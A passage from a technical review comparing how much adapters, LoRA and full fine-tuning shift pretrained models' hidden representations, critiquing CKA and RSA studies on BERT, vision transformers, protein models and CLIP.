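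He and colleagues trained models with both methods at the same five learning rates to test stability. RSA on those models would have shown whether the gap between the methods depends on the learning rate, but they report only task performance. For XLM-R-large, the learning rates in the name-recognition task were closer, at 0.00005 for adapters and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning.

The GLUE runs lasted 20 epochs, compared with three in the original BERT recipe. At a batch size of 16, that is about 4,600 steps on MRPC and 490,000 on MNLI. In a separate analysis with the full training sets, He and colleagues found that full fine-tuning overfitted easily on both small and large tasks, while adapters were more robust. The extra drift under full fine-tuning may therefore come partly from continuing to train after the model had learned the task.

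They usually kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, but they don't say whether they did so for the RSA analysis. If they used the last checkpoint, the comparison includes changes from overfitting. If they used the best one, the two methods may have trained for different numbers of steps. Plotting RSA against accuracy during training would show how much each method changes the representations to reach a given accuracy.

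The adapters learned the tasks about as well as full fine-tuning did, so a failure to learn does not explain why they drifted less. With full training data, the best development score on CoLA was 62.1 with adapters and 62.0 with full fine-tuning. On MRPC the scores were 87.3 and 87.5, and on SST-2 they were 92.2 and 92.7. Averaged over all checkpoints, adapters scored 4.0 points higher than full fine-tuning on CoLA and 0.8 points higher on each of the other two tasks, because full fine-tuning's performance deteriorated more during training.

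The RSA results appear only as plotted curves, so readers can see which method drifted less but not precisely how much less. The curves have no error bars, and He and colleagues mention no repeated runs for RSA, though they averaged their accuracy results over five random seeds. Readers therefore can't tell whether the gap at a given layer is larger than the normal variation between runs.

The 5,000 tokens give less certainty than 5,000 independent tokens would. MRPC has only 409 development examples, so about 12 tokens come from each sentence pair. Tuning is likely to change tokens from the same pair in related ways because they share a context.

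The RSA plots show models trained on the full training sets. Adapters reduced drift on these tasks, but their best scores were almost equal to those of full fine-tuning. The clear gains on GLUE came from models trained on 1,000 or 5,000 examples, and the study did not measure drift in those models.

Narrow adapters have less capacity to change a representation, but on the specialised tasks they did worse than both wide adapters and full fine-tuning. If wide adapters also change representations more, then better performance on these tasks came with more change. He et al. did not plot RSA by width, so whether wide adapters do change representations more is untested.

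The result may still be right despite these gaps, but mismatched settings can reverse such a comparison. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) first reported less drift with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but found the opposite after matching the rank and sample size.

### Whole texts and up to 1,000 labels

Jukić and Šnajder (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Language Model Tuning with Active Learning in Low-Resource Settings*, compared whole texts instead of single tokens. They were studying active learning, in which the model helps choose which examples people label next. They started with 100 labelled examples and added 50 at a time up to 1,000. The four tasks were to classify sentences as subjective or objective (SUBJ), questions by type (TREC), film reviews by sentiment (SST), and news articles by topic (AGN).

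They tuned BERT in full and with four lightweight methods:

- **Bottleneck adapters** in the positions that Houlsby and colleagues had used. The reduction factor of 16 gives a width of 48.
- **LoRA** of rank 8, in both the attention and the feed-forward weights.
- **Prefix-tuning**, which adds trainable vectors to the attention block of every layer and leaves the pretrained weights fixed.
- **UniPELT**, which combines the other three and uses trainable gates to control how much each contributes.

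For each pair of layers, they computed

CKA(lightweight model, base model) − CKA(fully tuned model, base model).

A positive value means that the lightweight model stayed closer to the base model. Up to the eighth layer, lightweight tuning preserved the representations much better than full fine-tuning. In the last four layers, the difference was close to zero, and at the second-to-last layer the fully fine-tuned model was closer to the base model. The pattern held for every active learning method, and the differences were larger than with randomly chosen training examples.

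Jukić and Šnajder call all four lightweight methods adapters, which makes the result easy to misread. Their main-text plot is for UniPELT on SUBJ. They say that other adapters and datasets gave similar patterns and refer readers to the appendix, but the appendix shows only UniPELT on the other three datasets. Neither the main text nor the appendix has a plot for the plain bottleneck adapter.

UniPELT is a poor substitute for the plain adapter, because the two performed quite differently. The table summarises each method's F1 scores as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen examples, with 1 as the maximum:

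| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Bottleneck adapter | LoRA | Prefix-tuning | UniPELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.928 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| TREC | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.877 |
| SST | 0.787 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.847 | 0.836 |
| AGN | 0.860 | 0.871 | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

UniPELT and prefix-tuning beat full fine-tuning on all four datasets. The bottleneck adapter was slightly worse on two and slightly better on the other two.

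Jukić (2025) revisits these experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*. The thesis again plots only UniPELT, but adds that the advantage in the early and middle layers was particularly pronounced with prefix-tuning and UniPELT. The advantage was therefore presumably smaller with the plain adapter and LoRA, though the thesis gives no figures for either. It no longer mentions the penultimate layer.

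This study used the same learning rates as the GLUE experiments of He and colleagues, 0.0001 for the lightweight methods and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, so it doesn't resolve that question either. Active learning normally has no spare labelled data for validation, so Jukić and Šnajder used an unusual rule for when to stop training. They measured the smoothness of each layer's representations during training and, according to the thesis, stopped when the peak of smoothness no longer moved towards earlier layers. The stopping point therefore depends on how the representations are changing across the layers and may differ between methods, which could affect the profile that the CKA plots show.

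The CKA scores may also need correction. Jukić and Šnajder chose CKA partly because it can handle representations with more dimensions than data points, but ordinary CKA is inflated in that situation, and they do not mention the debiased version. With one vector per text, the test sets would supply between 500 (TREC) and 7,600 (AGN) vectors. If full fine-tuning left fewer dimensions in use than UniPELT did, the bias would have exaggerated UniPELT's advantage.

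### Recording before or after the adapter

In *Étude de l’adaptation des gros modèles de langues par retour visuel*, a short French conference paper, Boucharenc, Ghannay and colleagues (2023) used CKA to study the plain bottleneck adapter. They tuned BERT on MRPC and STS-B and compared the base, fully fine-tuned and adapter-tuned models in pairs.

CKA between the base model and the fully fine-tuned model fell gradually with depth, from 1 to 0.2. With adapters, it fell more gradually, and the first layers barely changed. The paper does not report learning rates, adapter width or the number of runs.

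Boucharenc and colleagues' comparison favours the adapters because they took the vectors at the output of the frozen attention layers, before the adapter in the same position had acted on them. The adapter measurements therefore leave out that adapter's effect, and the first layer is guaranteed to match the pretrained model perfectly. The measurements for full fine-tuning, however, include the changes to the layer's own attention weights. The researchers caution readers to interpret the adapter result with this in mind.

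They then mapped the classification token's vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep near neighbours together. The adapter-tuned model's vectors stayed very close to the base model's at the attention outputs but looked completely different at the adapter outputs.

The second map doesn't prove that adapters reorganised the representations. Adding the same vector to every representation would move them all to another part of a UMAP plot but leave their CKA with the originals at exactly 1. An adapter's output also comes before the transformer's own skip connection and normalisation, so its scale may differ from that of the vectors it is compared with. Still, the contrast between the maps shows how much a conclusion about adapters can depend on where the representations are recorded.

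The similarity between the adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned models tended to persist through the layers and rose in the last one. The two methods may therefore have arrived at partly similar representations near the output, even though both had moved away from the base model.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

| | He and colleagues | Jukić and Šnajder | Boucharenc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
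| Layers 1 to 8 | Adapters closer to the base model | UniPELT much closer | Adapters closer |
| Layers 9 to 12 | Adapters closer | Almost no difference | Adapters closer |
| Layer 11 | Adapters closer | Full fine-tuning closer | No separate result |
| Measure | Cosine RSA | CKA | CKA |
| Vectors compared | 5,000 ordinary tokens | One for each text | Tokens |
| Recording point | Each layer, exact point not stated | Not stated | Frozen attention outputs |
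| Training examples | 3,700 to 392,000 | Up to 1,000 | 3,700 and 5,700 in the standard sets |

The studies also differ on where the gap is largest. He and colleagues found that both methods made most of their changes in the top layers, which makes a large gap in the lower layers unlikely. Jukić and Šnajder found their large gap in the lower and middle layers, so full fine-tuning on at most 1,000 examples must have changed those layers considerably.

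The classification token could explain this. Its vector is the same for every text before the first layer, because the token and its position never change. In the early layers, it varies only through what attention adds from other tokens. CKA subtracts the average and compares these small variations, so even slight tuning could lower the score a lot. Jukić and Šnajder do not say whether they used this token or averaged all the tokens. If they used it, their early-layer gap may reflect a small absolute change.

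Using one vector per text could also make the gap disappear near the output. Suppose that tuning on a two-class task leaves a late layer with only one direction of variation, which separates the classes. In the formula for CKA by principal components, the tuned model then has a single component. Its variance cancels, which leaves

CKA = Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ·v)² / √Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where v is the pattern of class labels across the texts, and λᵢ and uᵢ describe the base model as before. Nothing in this formula depends on the tuning method or on how far apart it moved the classes. If the base layer has 10 equally strong components that together account for 60 per cent of the variation in the labels, CKA is 0.6 / √10 ≈ 0.19 for both adapters and full fine-tuning.

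Real layers are less extreme, but some evidence suggests that late layers tend in this direction. Phang and colleagues found that the classification token's late representations were similar across separate fine-tuning runs on the same task, and Boucharenc and colleagues found that adapters and full fine-tuning became more alike in the last layer. He and colleagues compared ordinary tokens, which do not have to separate the classes in this way. Adapters could therefore preserve those tokens' representations better than full fine-tuning does, even if both methods changed the classification token by the same amount.

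The choice of measure is a less convincing explanation. Adapters can add nearly the same vector to every token, which may lower cosine RSA but does not affect CKA. If this were the main difference between the studies, adapters should have looked worse in the RSA study, but they looked better. However, in BERT's eleventh layer, where the two studies disagree most directly, the RSA score depends largely on the single coordinate that Timkey and van Schijndel identified. If adapter tuning and full fine-tuning affected that coordinate differently, this could have produced much of the RSA gap in that layer.

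The amount of training also differed greatly. At a batch size of 16, one pass over 1,000 examples takes 63 steps, while one pass over MNLI takes 24,500. Full fine-tuning may need many more steps than Jukić and Šnajder used before its late layers drift further than those of a lightweight model. But the gap in the late layers can still appear with small training sets. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports much lower CKA with full fine-tuning than with LoRA in the deepest layers.

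With the same method, how much each layer changes can still depend on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) introduces a method that trains only small slices of the pretrained weight matrices, and compares CKA across six GLUE tasks. On MRPC and QQP, the final layer stayed close to the base model even with larger slices. On SST-2 and CoLA, the upper layers drifted more as the slices grew. He and colleagues included three of these four tasks, but the similar trend they report is about which method caused less drift, not how much each task changed the model.

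Low drift in the early layers may also mean that adapters there add little to task performance. Son, Son and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Adapters Matter*, put an adapter in one layer of BERT-base at a time and trained it on MNLI or QNLI. Accuracy depended on which layer had the adapter, and adapters near the input seemed to contribute less. When they trained adapters in all the layers, the representations from several adapters were close to their final form early in training.

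One method saves memory by using 1 − CKA to measure how far each adapted layer has drifted from the same layer of the original model, then stopping training early for the adapters in the layers that have drifted least. In BERT-large with LoRA, which the researchers count as a kind of adapter, this cut memory use from 20.4 to 12.1 gigabytes without hurting performance. The average GLUE score was 85.0, compared with 84.7 when every adapter trained to the end.

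## Why would an adapter keep representations close to the pretrained ones?

He et al. attributed the smaller drift in BERT to the frozen weights and the adapters' skip connections, but neither feature limits how far a representation can move. Even a very narrow adapter can, in principle, change a layer drastically. The low drift therefore depends largely on how training sets the adapter's weights.

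### How a change passes from layer to layer

Let h be the vectors that one layer of the base model outputs for a text, and h + δ the tuned model's vectors at the same layer. The difference δ is the displacement, which causes the drift. Let F be the next layer of the base model and F′ the same layer after tuning. The displacement after that layer is

δ_next = [F(h + δ) − F(h)] + [F′(h + δ) − F(h + δ)].

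The first bracket is the displacement carried over from earlier layers. For a small δ it is roughly Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of the layer's sensitivities to each input coordinate. The second bracket is the displacement that training adds in this layer. It comes from changed weights in full fine-tuning, and from the corrections W_up f(W_down s) and the retrained normalisation settings in adapter tuning.

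A small early correction can grow even if every later layer is frozen. Suppose an adapter adds (0, 0.1) to the vector (1, 0), and each of the next two layers turns a vector (x, y) into (1.5x + y, 1.5y). After those two layers, the difference made by the adapter has grown from length 0.1 to 0.375.

| Position | Base vector | Displacement | Displacement relative to base vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the adapter | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 10% |
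| After one frozen layer | (1.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.15) | 12% |
| After two frozen layers | (2.25, 0) | (0.3, 0.225) | 17% |

The second bracket is zero in both frozen layers, so all of the growth comes from the first.

Trained networks can amplify disturbances as they pass through later layers. *Later Is Better* (2026) introduced disturbances at different depths of a 12-layer vision transformer, and early ones grew much more than late ones in every condition. *ViT-AdaLA* (2026) replaced the attention in a vision transformer with an approximation that needs less compute. The errors from replacing attention in one layer at a time added up to 0.35, but replacing it in all layers together gave an error of 2.28 at the output. The two figures were measured at different points in the network, so their ratio is not an amplification factor.

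Later layers can also shrink a displacement. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that some language model layers respond to certain changes in their input with an equal and opposite change. The skip connection carries the original change forward, and the layer's response cancels most of it.

Frozen layers pass on a given displacement in the same way whichever method produced it. So if adapters cause less drift at every layer, the displacements they add must either be smaller or point in directions that later layers amplify less.

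### Testing the possible causes

An adapter is initialised to be nearly the identity function, so an adapter-tuned model starts close to the base model. Full fine-tuning starts from exactly the base model, so the near-identity start can't explain why adapters end up closer. Starting near the identity does prevent the damage that a randomly initialised layer would cause. If the adapter's initial weights have standard deviation σ, its first correction is about σ²√(dm) times as long as its input, where d is the input's dimension and m is the adapter's width. With σ = 0.01 and a width of 64 in BERT-base, the correction is about 2 per cent of the input's length.

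The starting point may matter more if the optimiser uses weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights towards zero. An adapter with zero weights makes no correction, so weight decay pulls the model back towards the base model. In full fine-tuning, ordinary weight decay shrinks the pretrained weights, which pulls the model away from the base model.

An adapter's internal skip connection adds its input to its output, so an adapter with near-zero weights starts close to the identity function. Without this connection, the adapter would reduce the output of the attention or feed-forward block to near zero. The connection does not limit the correction that the adapter learns during training. The transformer's own skip connections do not explain why adapters would stay closer to the pretrained representations than full fine-tuning, because both methods have them and they carry changes to the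 representations forward along with the original information.

An adapter's narrow width limits the directions of its corrections but not their size. Apart from a fixed offset, each correction is a weighted sum of the m columns of W_up. At width 64, the corrections from one adapter therefore vary along at most 64 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions. Doubling W_up would double each weighted sum without adding any dimensions.

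Even an adapter of width 1 can cause severe drift. Take a layer whose variance is spread equally over 100 directions, and let u be one of them, with length 1. Suppose that training sets W_down to εuᵀ and W_up to (9/ε)u, where ε is a small number. The function f in He and colleagues' adapters is tanh, which is nearly linear close to zero, so the correction is about 9(u·h)u. This makes the component along u ten times as large and its variance 100 times as large. The other 99 directions do not change, but CKA with the base layer falls to

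(100 + 99) / (√100 × √(100² + 99)) ≈ 0.20.

Nothing in the design rules this out.

Freezing a layer's weights fixes the function it computes, but its output can still change if its input does. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) tested how much this matters in a small image-recognition network by freezing the 55 per cent of units that contributed most and training the rest to recognise digits. The network kept 43.8 per cent accuracy on its original task when the connections from trainable units into frozen ones were cut, but only 5.7 per cent when they were left in place.

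Transformers normally leave such paths open. Aguilar froze all the attention weights in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, along with the roughly one-third of its feed-forward weights whose updates would disturb the output most. The model's lowest score on three older question-answering tests was 62.5 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent with LoRA, which freezes every pretrained weight. The model learned about 99 per cent of the new facts with either method. These scores measure accuracy, not drift, but they show that freezing more weights doesn't always protect a model better.

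Whether weights count as frozen or changed also depends partly on how we write the network. If f were linear, we could multiply the adapter after the feed-forward block into the block's last matrix, and the same network would then count as having changed weights. Freezing matters because it limits which new functions a layer can compute.

**Adapters train fewer parameters.** If each weight changes by the same amount, training fewer weights produces a smaller total update. However, He and colleagues used a higher learning rate for adapters, which roughly offset this difference. Evidence on whether capacity affects drift from the pretrained model comes mainly from LoRA and related methods.

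In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, K (2026) trained the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B to follow instructions, applying LoRA to the attention weights at four ranks. The table compares the lowest rank with the highest, which had eight times as many trainable weights.

| Layer | Length of displacement, rank 4 | Length of displacement, rank 32 | CKA with base, rank 4 | CKA with base, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
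| 5 | 18.1 | 22.3 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 18 | 61.3 | 73.9 | 0.987 | 0.960 |
| 22 | 80.7 | 93.5 | 0.983 | 0.955 |
| 32 | 188.3 | 193.4 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 38 | 321.1 | 330.8 | 0.938 | 0.950 |

Raising the adapter's rank, and so its capacity, increased drift in the middle layers but not in the late ones, where drift was greatest. Each rank was tested with only one training run, so the small differences may be due to chance. The tuned models also gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts, so they are a poor guide to models that have learned a new task.

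K describes the displacement at each layer as the contribution of LoRA's added matrices, BA, to that layer. By the formula above, the displacement also includes everything carried over from earlier layers, so its roughly 18-fold growth between layers 5 and 38 does not show that LoRA adds more in late layers. Some of the growth may also reflect the vectors generally getting longer with depth.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that the size of a LoRA update depends mainly on a scaling factor, α, not on the rank. K raised α along with the rank, from 8 to 64, yet the displacements barely grew. Training may have offset the larger α by learning smaller matrices.

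The effect of capacity can also depend on the task. In *SliceFine*, widening the trained slices from 1 to 7 rows or columns increased drift on SST-2 and CoLA, while CKA stayed high on MRPC and QQP. The comparison is biased towards high CKA on MRPC and QQP, because the "pretrained" model was a RoBERTa that had already trained for 100 steps on MRPC. Both tasks involve recognising paraphrases, so the model had less left to learn. Accuracy on them was already high with the narrowest slices, whereas accuracy on SST-2 and CoLA improved with wider ones. Extra capacity may therefore increase drift mainly on tasks where it improves accuracy.

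### Which directions does training choose?

A method could also cause little drift by reusing what the base model already represents. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026) reports that when several features could help with a task, LoRA favoured those already common in the pretraining data, while full fine-tuning favoured simple features on every task. If bottleneck adapters behave the same way as LoRA, they may need to build fewer new features. Reuse does not guarantee low drift, though. In the width-1 example, CKA fell to 0.20 even though the adapter only strengthened a direction that the base model already used.

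Weight updates differ in the same general way. In a study of Llama-2-7B cited by *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), capturing 90 per cent of the variance in full fine-tuning's weight update took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update. Even LoRA may not use all the directions available to it. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* attributes LoRA's success to training's tendency to keep updates small, effectively low in rank, and aligned with the pretrained structure. Past a threshold that varied with the task and model, the updates spread into less useful directions and performance worsened. This supports the view that low drift is a tendency that further training can undo.

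K's study seems to support the opposite view. K trained sparse autoencoders on the displacements and compared their features with 16,384 features from autoencoders trained on the base model. The average cosine between a LoRA feature and its closest match was only 0.071, which K takes as evidence that LoRA uses directions largely separate from those of the base model. By chance, the best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067. K gives the chance value as about zero, which would be right for a single random pair. A result so close to chance could also mean that the autoencoders had not learned stable features. K did not compare two autoencoders trained on the same base model, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

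Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, give clearer evidence on direction. They tuned 18 language models on 17 tasks and measured the displacement at the last token of each input. They split it into its average over all inputs, δ̄, and a remainder that differs between inputs. The mean squared lengths add up:

mean of ‖δ(x)‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + mean of ‖δ(x) − δ̄‖².

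The shared part, δ̄, accounted for 83 per cent of the total with LoRA and 81 per cent with full fine-tuning. Each method moved the representations of nearly all inputs in much the same direction.

LoRA shifts the representations of different inputs in similar directions even before training. With a random, untrained LoRA, the average cosine between each input's displacement and the shared displacement was 0.84, compared with 0.91 after training. Hidden representations tend to share a large average vector, and a fixed matrix maps that vector to the same result for every input.

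Training does determine the direction in which the inputs move. Gröger and colleagues separately trained a "shift adapter", which adds one learned vector per layer to every token, whatever the input. The cosine similarity between its learned shift and LoRA's shared part was 0.64, compared with 0.06 for the random LoRA. The shift adapter averaged 74.6 per cent accuracy, almost the same as rank-8 LoRA (74.5) and well above the base model (62.0).

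LoRA's low rank does not explain the shared direction. Gröger and colleagues also trained the same matrices without a rank limit, using a smaller set of behaviours such as answering in French or copying the input. The shared part accounted for 95 per cent of what the update added, compared with 90 per cent for LoRA. A weight update can therefore have a high rank and still shift the representations of most inputs in the same direction.

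### A shift that CKA cannot detect

Adding the same vector to every representation can lower cosine RSA but not CKA, so if tuning mostly adds a shared shift, CKA does not measure most of the displacement. A bottleneck adapter can easily produce such a shift, since the offset after W_up adds the same vector to every token. CKA may therefore understate how much adapters change a model.

This is an inference from the LoRA results, because Gröger and colleagues did not study bottleneck adapters or compare drift scores before and after removing the shift. The shared part of the change was almost as large with full fine-tuning as with LoRA, so CKA would miss a similar proportion of the change with either method. The inference therefore does not imply that CKA is biased towards adapters.

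The shift begins to affect CKA in later layers, because its effect there differs between inputs. For example, the earlier comparison of RSA and CKA used the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and adding (3, 0) to each gave an RSA score of 0.37 and a CKA of 1. Now suppose a frozen layer adds the first coordinate to the second whenever the first is positive.

| Input | Base model, after the frozen layer | Shifted model, after the frozen layer |
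|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |
| b | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |
| c | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| d | (0, −1) | (3, 2) |

In the base model, only vector a has a positive first coordinate, so the layer changes only a. After the shift, it changes all four vectors. CKA falls from 1 to 0.92, while RSA rises from 0.37 to 0.49. CKA now reflects the shift, although the frozen layer itself has not changed.

In BERT, a shift that an adapter adds equally to every token can become uneven before the layer produces its output. Layer normalisation follows each adapter and divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, which makes the shift larger for some tokens than for others. A shift from the adapter after attention also passes through the feed-forward block. CKA would therefore miss most of the shift just after the adapter, but only part of it at the end of the layer.

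A direct test would compare BERT models tuned to the same accuracy with bottleneck adapters and with full fine-tuning, computing cosine RSA at each layer before and after subtracting each model's average vector. If the subtraction raised RSA much more for the adapter-tuned model, a larger part of that model's drift would come from a shift shared by all its vectors, and CKA would miss more of its change than of the fully fine-tuned model's.

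## Does the difference hold for LoRA and under matched training settings?

LoRA changed hidden representations less than full fine-tuning in most studies that compared the two, as bottleneck adapters did in BERT. At least one vision study found the opposite, though differences in learning rate probably explain much of that result. Few studies have compared these changes at equal learning rates or equal task performance, so it is hard to tell how much of the usual gap comes from LoRA itself.

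### Studies that agree with the adapter result

In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on image classification with very little training data. Most tasks had 2 to 15 classes, and no class had more than 10 training images. The researchers tuned a 12-layer vision transformer and computed CKA between the tuned and base models at each layer, numbered 0 to 11. Both methods had high CKA in layer 0, but in layers 9 to 11 CKA was clearly lower with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. The paper shows these scores only in a plot, without the number of tasks or runs behind the curves.

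LoRA drifted less than full fine-tuning but learned no less well. Over 6,000 tasks, it averaged 77.7 per cent accuracy, against 76.8 per cent for full fine-tuning. The effect size for accuracy, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, was a small 0.22. The paper gives no effect size for CKA. Luo and colleagues treat full fine-tuning's larger drift as a strength because it means the method reshapes the deep layers more freely, whereas He and colleagues had counted low drift as the strength. The larger drift brought no visible gain in accuracy on these tasks or with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With that encoder, full fine-tuning averaged 81.0 per cent, LoRA 81.2 and bottleneck adapters 81.4.

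LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, even though it changed the representations less. In each layer, LoRA moved the weights by a distance of 0.4 to 1.0, and full fine-tuning moved them by 0.01 to 0.07. One possible reason is that full fine-tuning builds its update from the vectors a layer receives. LoRA usually starts with a random matrix A, so much of its update may respond to directions that rarely appear in the inputs.

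Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of models in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*. They trained 14 protein language models, which are transformers pretrained on amino acid sequences, to predict properties such as solubility and fluorescence. They tuned each model in full and with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. They used three random seeds and compared token vectors from held-out proteins. QLoRA often kept the early layers closer to the pretrained model than full fine-tuning did. Both methods changed the middle and late layers, but QLoRA generally changed them less.

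Reducing the weights to 4 bits shifts the representations slightly even before training, so if the reference model had full-precision weights, the comparison understates how close LoRA alone would have stayed to it. Zeisler and colleagues used ordinary CKA, but comparing tokens instead of whole proteins gives a larger sample, which inflates the similarity scores less.

The smaller models could be trained with the same learning rate under full fine-tuning and QLoRA, but the larger models tended to need a rate about ten times lower for full fine-tuning. Unequal learning rates are therefore partly a practical necessity, because using one rate for both methods can leave one of the models badly trained.

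Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained language models on several tasks in sequence and reports final-layer similarities of 0.9973 for LoRA and 0.9902 for full fine-tuning. To measure how close the tasks lie to each other within one tuned model, Pandey averaged the hidden representations for each task into one vector and computed the cosine between the vectors for different tasks. The calculation doesn't use the base model, so the scores don't measure drift from it. If training moved the vectors for every task in the same direction, the score could stay high even though the model had drifted a long way.

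Pandey repeated the comparison on GPT-2 with eight seeds and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.9973 for LoRA (standard deviation 0.0016) and 0.9897 for full fine-tuning (0.0069). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013) and is about one and a half times the pooled standard deviation. It is still small in absolute terms, as the two cosines correspond to angles of about 4 and 8 degrees. The experimental set-up mattered far more than the tuning method, since full fine-tuning scored 0.89 and 0.85 in two of Pandey's other GPT-2 experiments.

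### A reversal on medical images

*Medical Image Segmentation*, by Emre Kutlusan and Yongmin Li, reports the clearest result against the usual pattern. Kutlusan and Li adapted DINOv2-Small, a 22-million-weight vision transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, to outline polyps in colonoscopy images and lesions in close-up photographs of skin. For LoRA, they trained updates to the query and value matrices in every attention block.

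In Kutlusan and Li's first CKA analysis, LoRA preserved the early blocks, as expected, while full fine-tuning changed blocks throughout the network. But they had analysed the polyp images with ordinary CKA at rank 32 and the skin images with debiased CKA at rank 8, and the sample sizes differed. When they repeated both analyses with debiased CKA, matched ranks and a fixed sample size, LoRA had drifted further than full fine-tuning at every block, on both kinds of image and at both ranks, and they now regard the first analysis as wrong.

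They attribute the error to the mismatched ranks and sample sizes, not to the choice of estimator. This explanation is incomplete. The corrected result was the same at ranks 8 and 32, so a difference in rank cannot have reversed it. Sample size should have little systematic effect on debiased CKA, which the skin analysis already used. The paper gives neither the sample sizes nor the CKA values, so readers cannot check the explanation.

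The first analysis may also have used different models, though Kutlusan and Li do not say which models it used. They mention an earlier run in which full fine-tuning had a single learning rate for the whole encoder. Models trained that way would probably drift more in their early blocks, which is the pattern the first analysis found.

The final training settings make the corrected result plausible. LoRA had a learning rate of 0.0001 at every depth. Full fine-tuning had a base rate of 0.000005 with *layer-wise decay*, which multiplied the rate by 0.75 for each step down the network. If the top block trained at the full base rate, the lowest of the 12 blocks trained at

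0.000005 × 0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.0000002,

almost 500 times lower than LoRA's rate. The same rate has different effects on different kinds of weights, but this is a very large difference.

Kutlusan and Li attribute LoRA's greater drift to the decay, which kept full fine-tuning's lower layers near their pretrained state. This explains the lower blocks better than the top one, which had little or no decay. LoRA's learning rate was still 20 times as high in the top block, whose output also includes any drift carried up from below. Computing CKA for fully fine-tuned models trained with and without decay would show how much drift the decay prevents.

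LoRA's greater drift did not make it worse at the task. The next table shows Dice scores for polyps, averaged over three seeds. A score of 1 means the predicted and correct outlines overlap perfectly.

| Test set | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir | 0.8825 | 0.8767 | +0.0058 | 0.0003 |
| CVC-ClinicDB | 0.8485 | 0.8384 | +0.0101 | 0.0194 |
| CVC-ColonDB | 0.7401 | 0.7380 | +0.0022 | 0.0001 |
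| ETIS | 0.6986 | 0.6856 | +0.0130 | 0.1191 |
| CVC-T | 0.8671 | 0.8665 | +0.0006 | 0.3931 |

LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on all five sets while training 2.7 per cent as many weights. All 60 images in CVC-T also appear in CVC-ColonDB, so the sets are not fully independent. LoRA's outlines included more of the surrounding tissue on the last three sets, which came from sources not used in training.

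For skin lesions, the better method depended on LoRA's rank. At rank 8, full fine-tuning did significantly better on two of the three test sets. At rank 32, LoRA did significantly better on two, and the third showed no clear difference. LoRA had drifted further at both ranks, so the amount of drift did not predict which method performed better. Kutlusan and Li also reject the idea that LoRA generalised well in their experiments because it stayed closer to its starting point.

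LoRA's limited rank was probably not the main difference between the methods. When Kutlusan and Li kept only the 32 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix of a fully fine-tuned polyp model, the Dice score fell by at most 0.007 on any test set. Rank-32 updates could therefore have captured most of what full fine-tuning learned, although full fine-tuning changed more matrices than LoRA did.

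### What happens at equal learning rates

In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) trained CLIP with both methods at the same four learning rates. The two tasks were classifying satellite images (EuroSAT) and classifying cat and dog breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pets). Xia used five seeds for each combination, for a total of 80 runs.

The main measurement was attention entropy, which shows how widely the classification token spreads its attention over the 49 patches of an image. If pⱼ is the weight on patch j, the entropy is

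−Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ.

Attention entropy is 0 when one patch receives all the attention and about 5.61 when all 49 patches receive equal attention. Xia measured how much tuning raised or lowered it relative to the base model.

On the satellite images, full fine-tuning raised entropy by 1.8 per cent at the lowest learning rate and lowered it by 4.0 per cent at the highest. LoRA raised it by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent at all four rates. A study that used only the lowest or only the highest rate would therefore have found similar or opposite effects for the two methods, depending on which it chose.

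A separate set of full fine-tuning runs on the satellite images extended the range to a fifth, higher rate:

| Learning rate | Task accuracy | Change in attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 98.85% | +1.45% |
| 0.000005 | 99.11% | +0.33% |
| 0.00001 | 99.30% | −0.14% |
| 0.00005 | 98.89% | −4.19% |
| 0.0001 | 97.85% | −10.40% |

The models trained at learning rates of 0.000001 and 0.00005 had almost the same accuracy but very different attention. Matching two methods on accuracy therefore does not remove the influence of the learning rate, and a researcher could make full fine-tuning look gentle or destructive by choosing the rate.

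Attention entropy is only a rough guide to drift in hidden representations. A tuned model could attend to completely different patches and still have the same entropy as before. A layer's output can also change while its attention weights stay the same, because both methods trained the value matrices and full fine-tuning also trained the feed-forward blocks.

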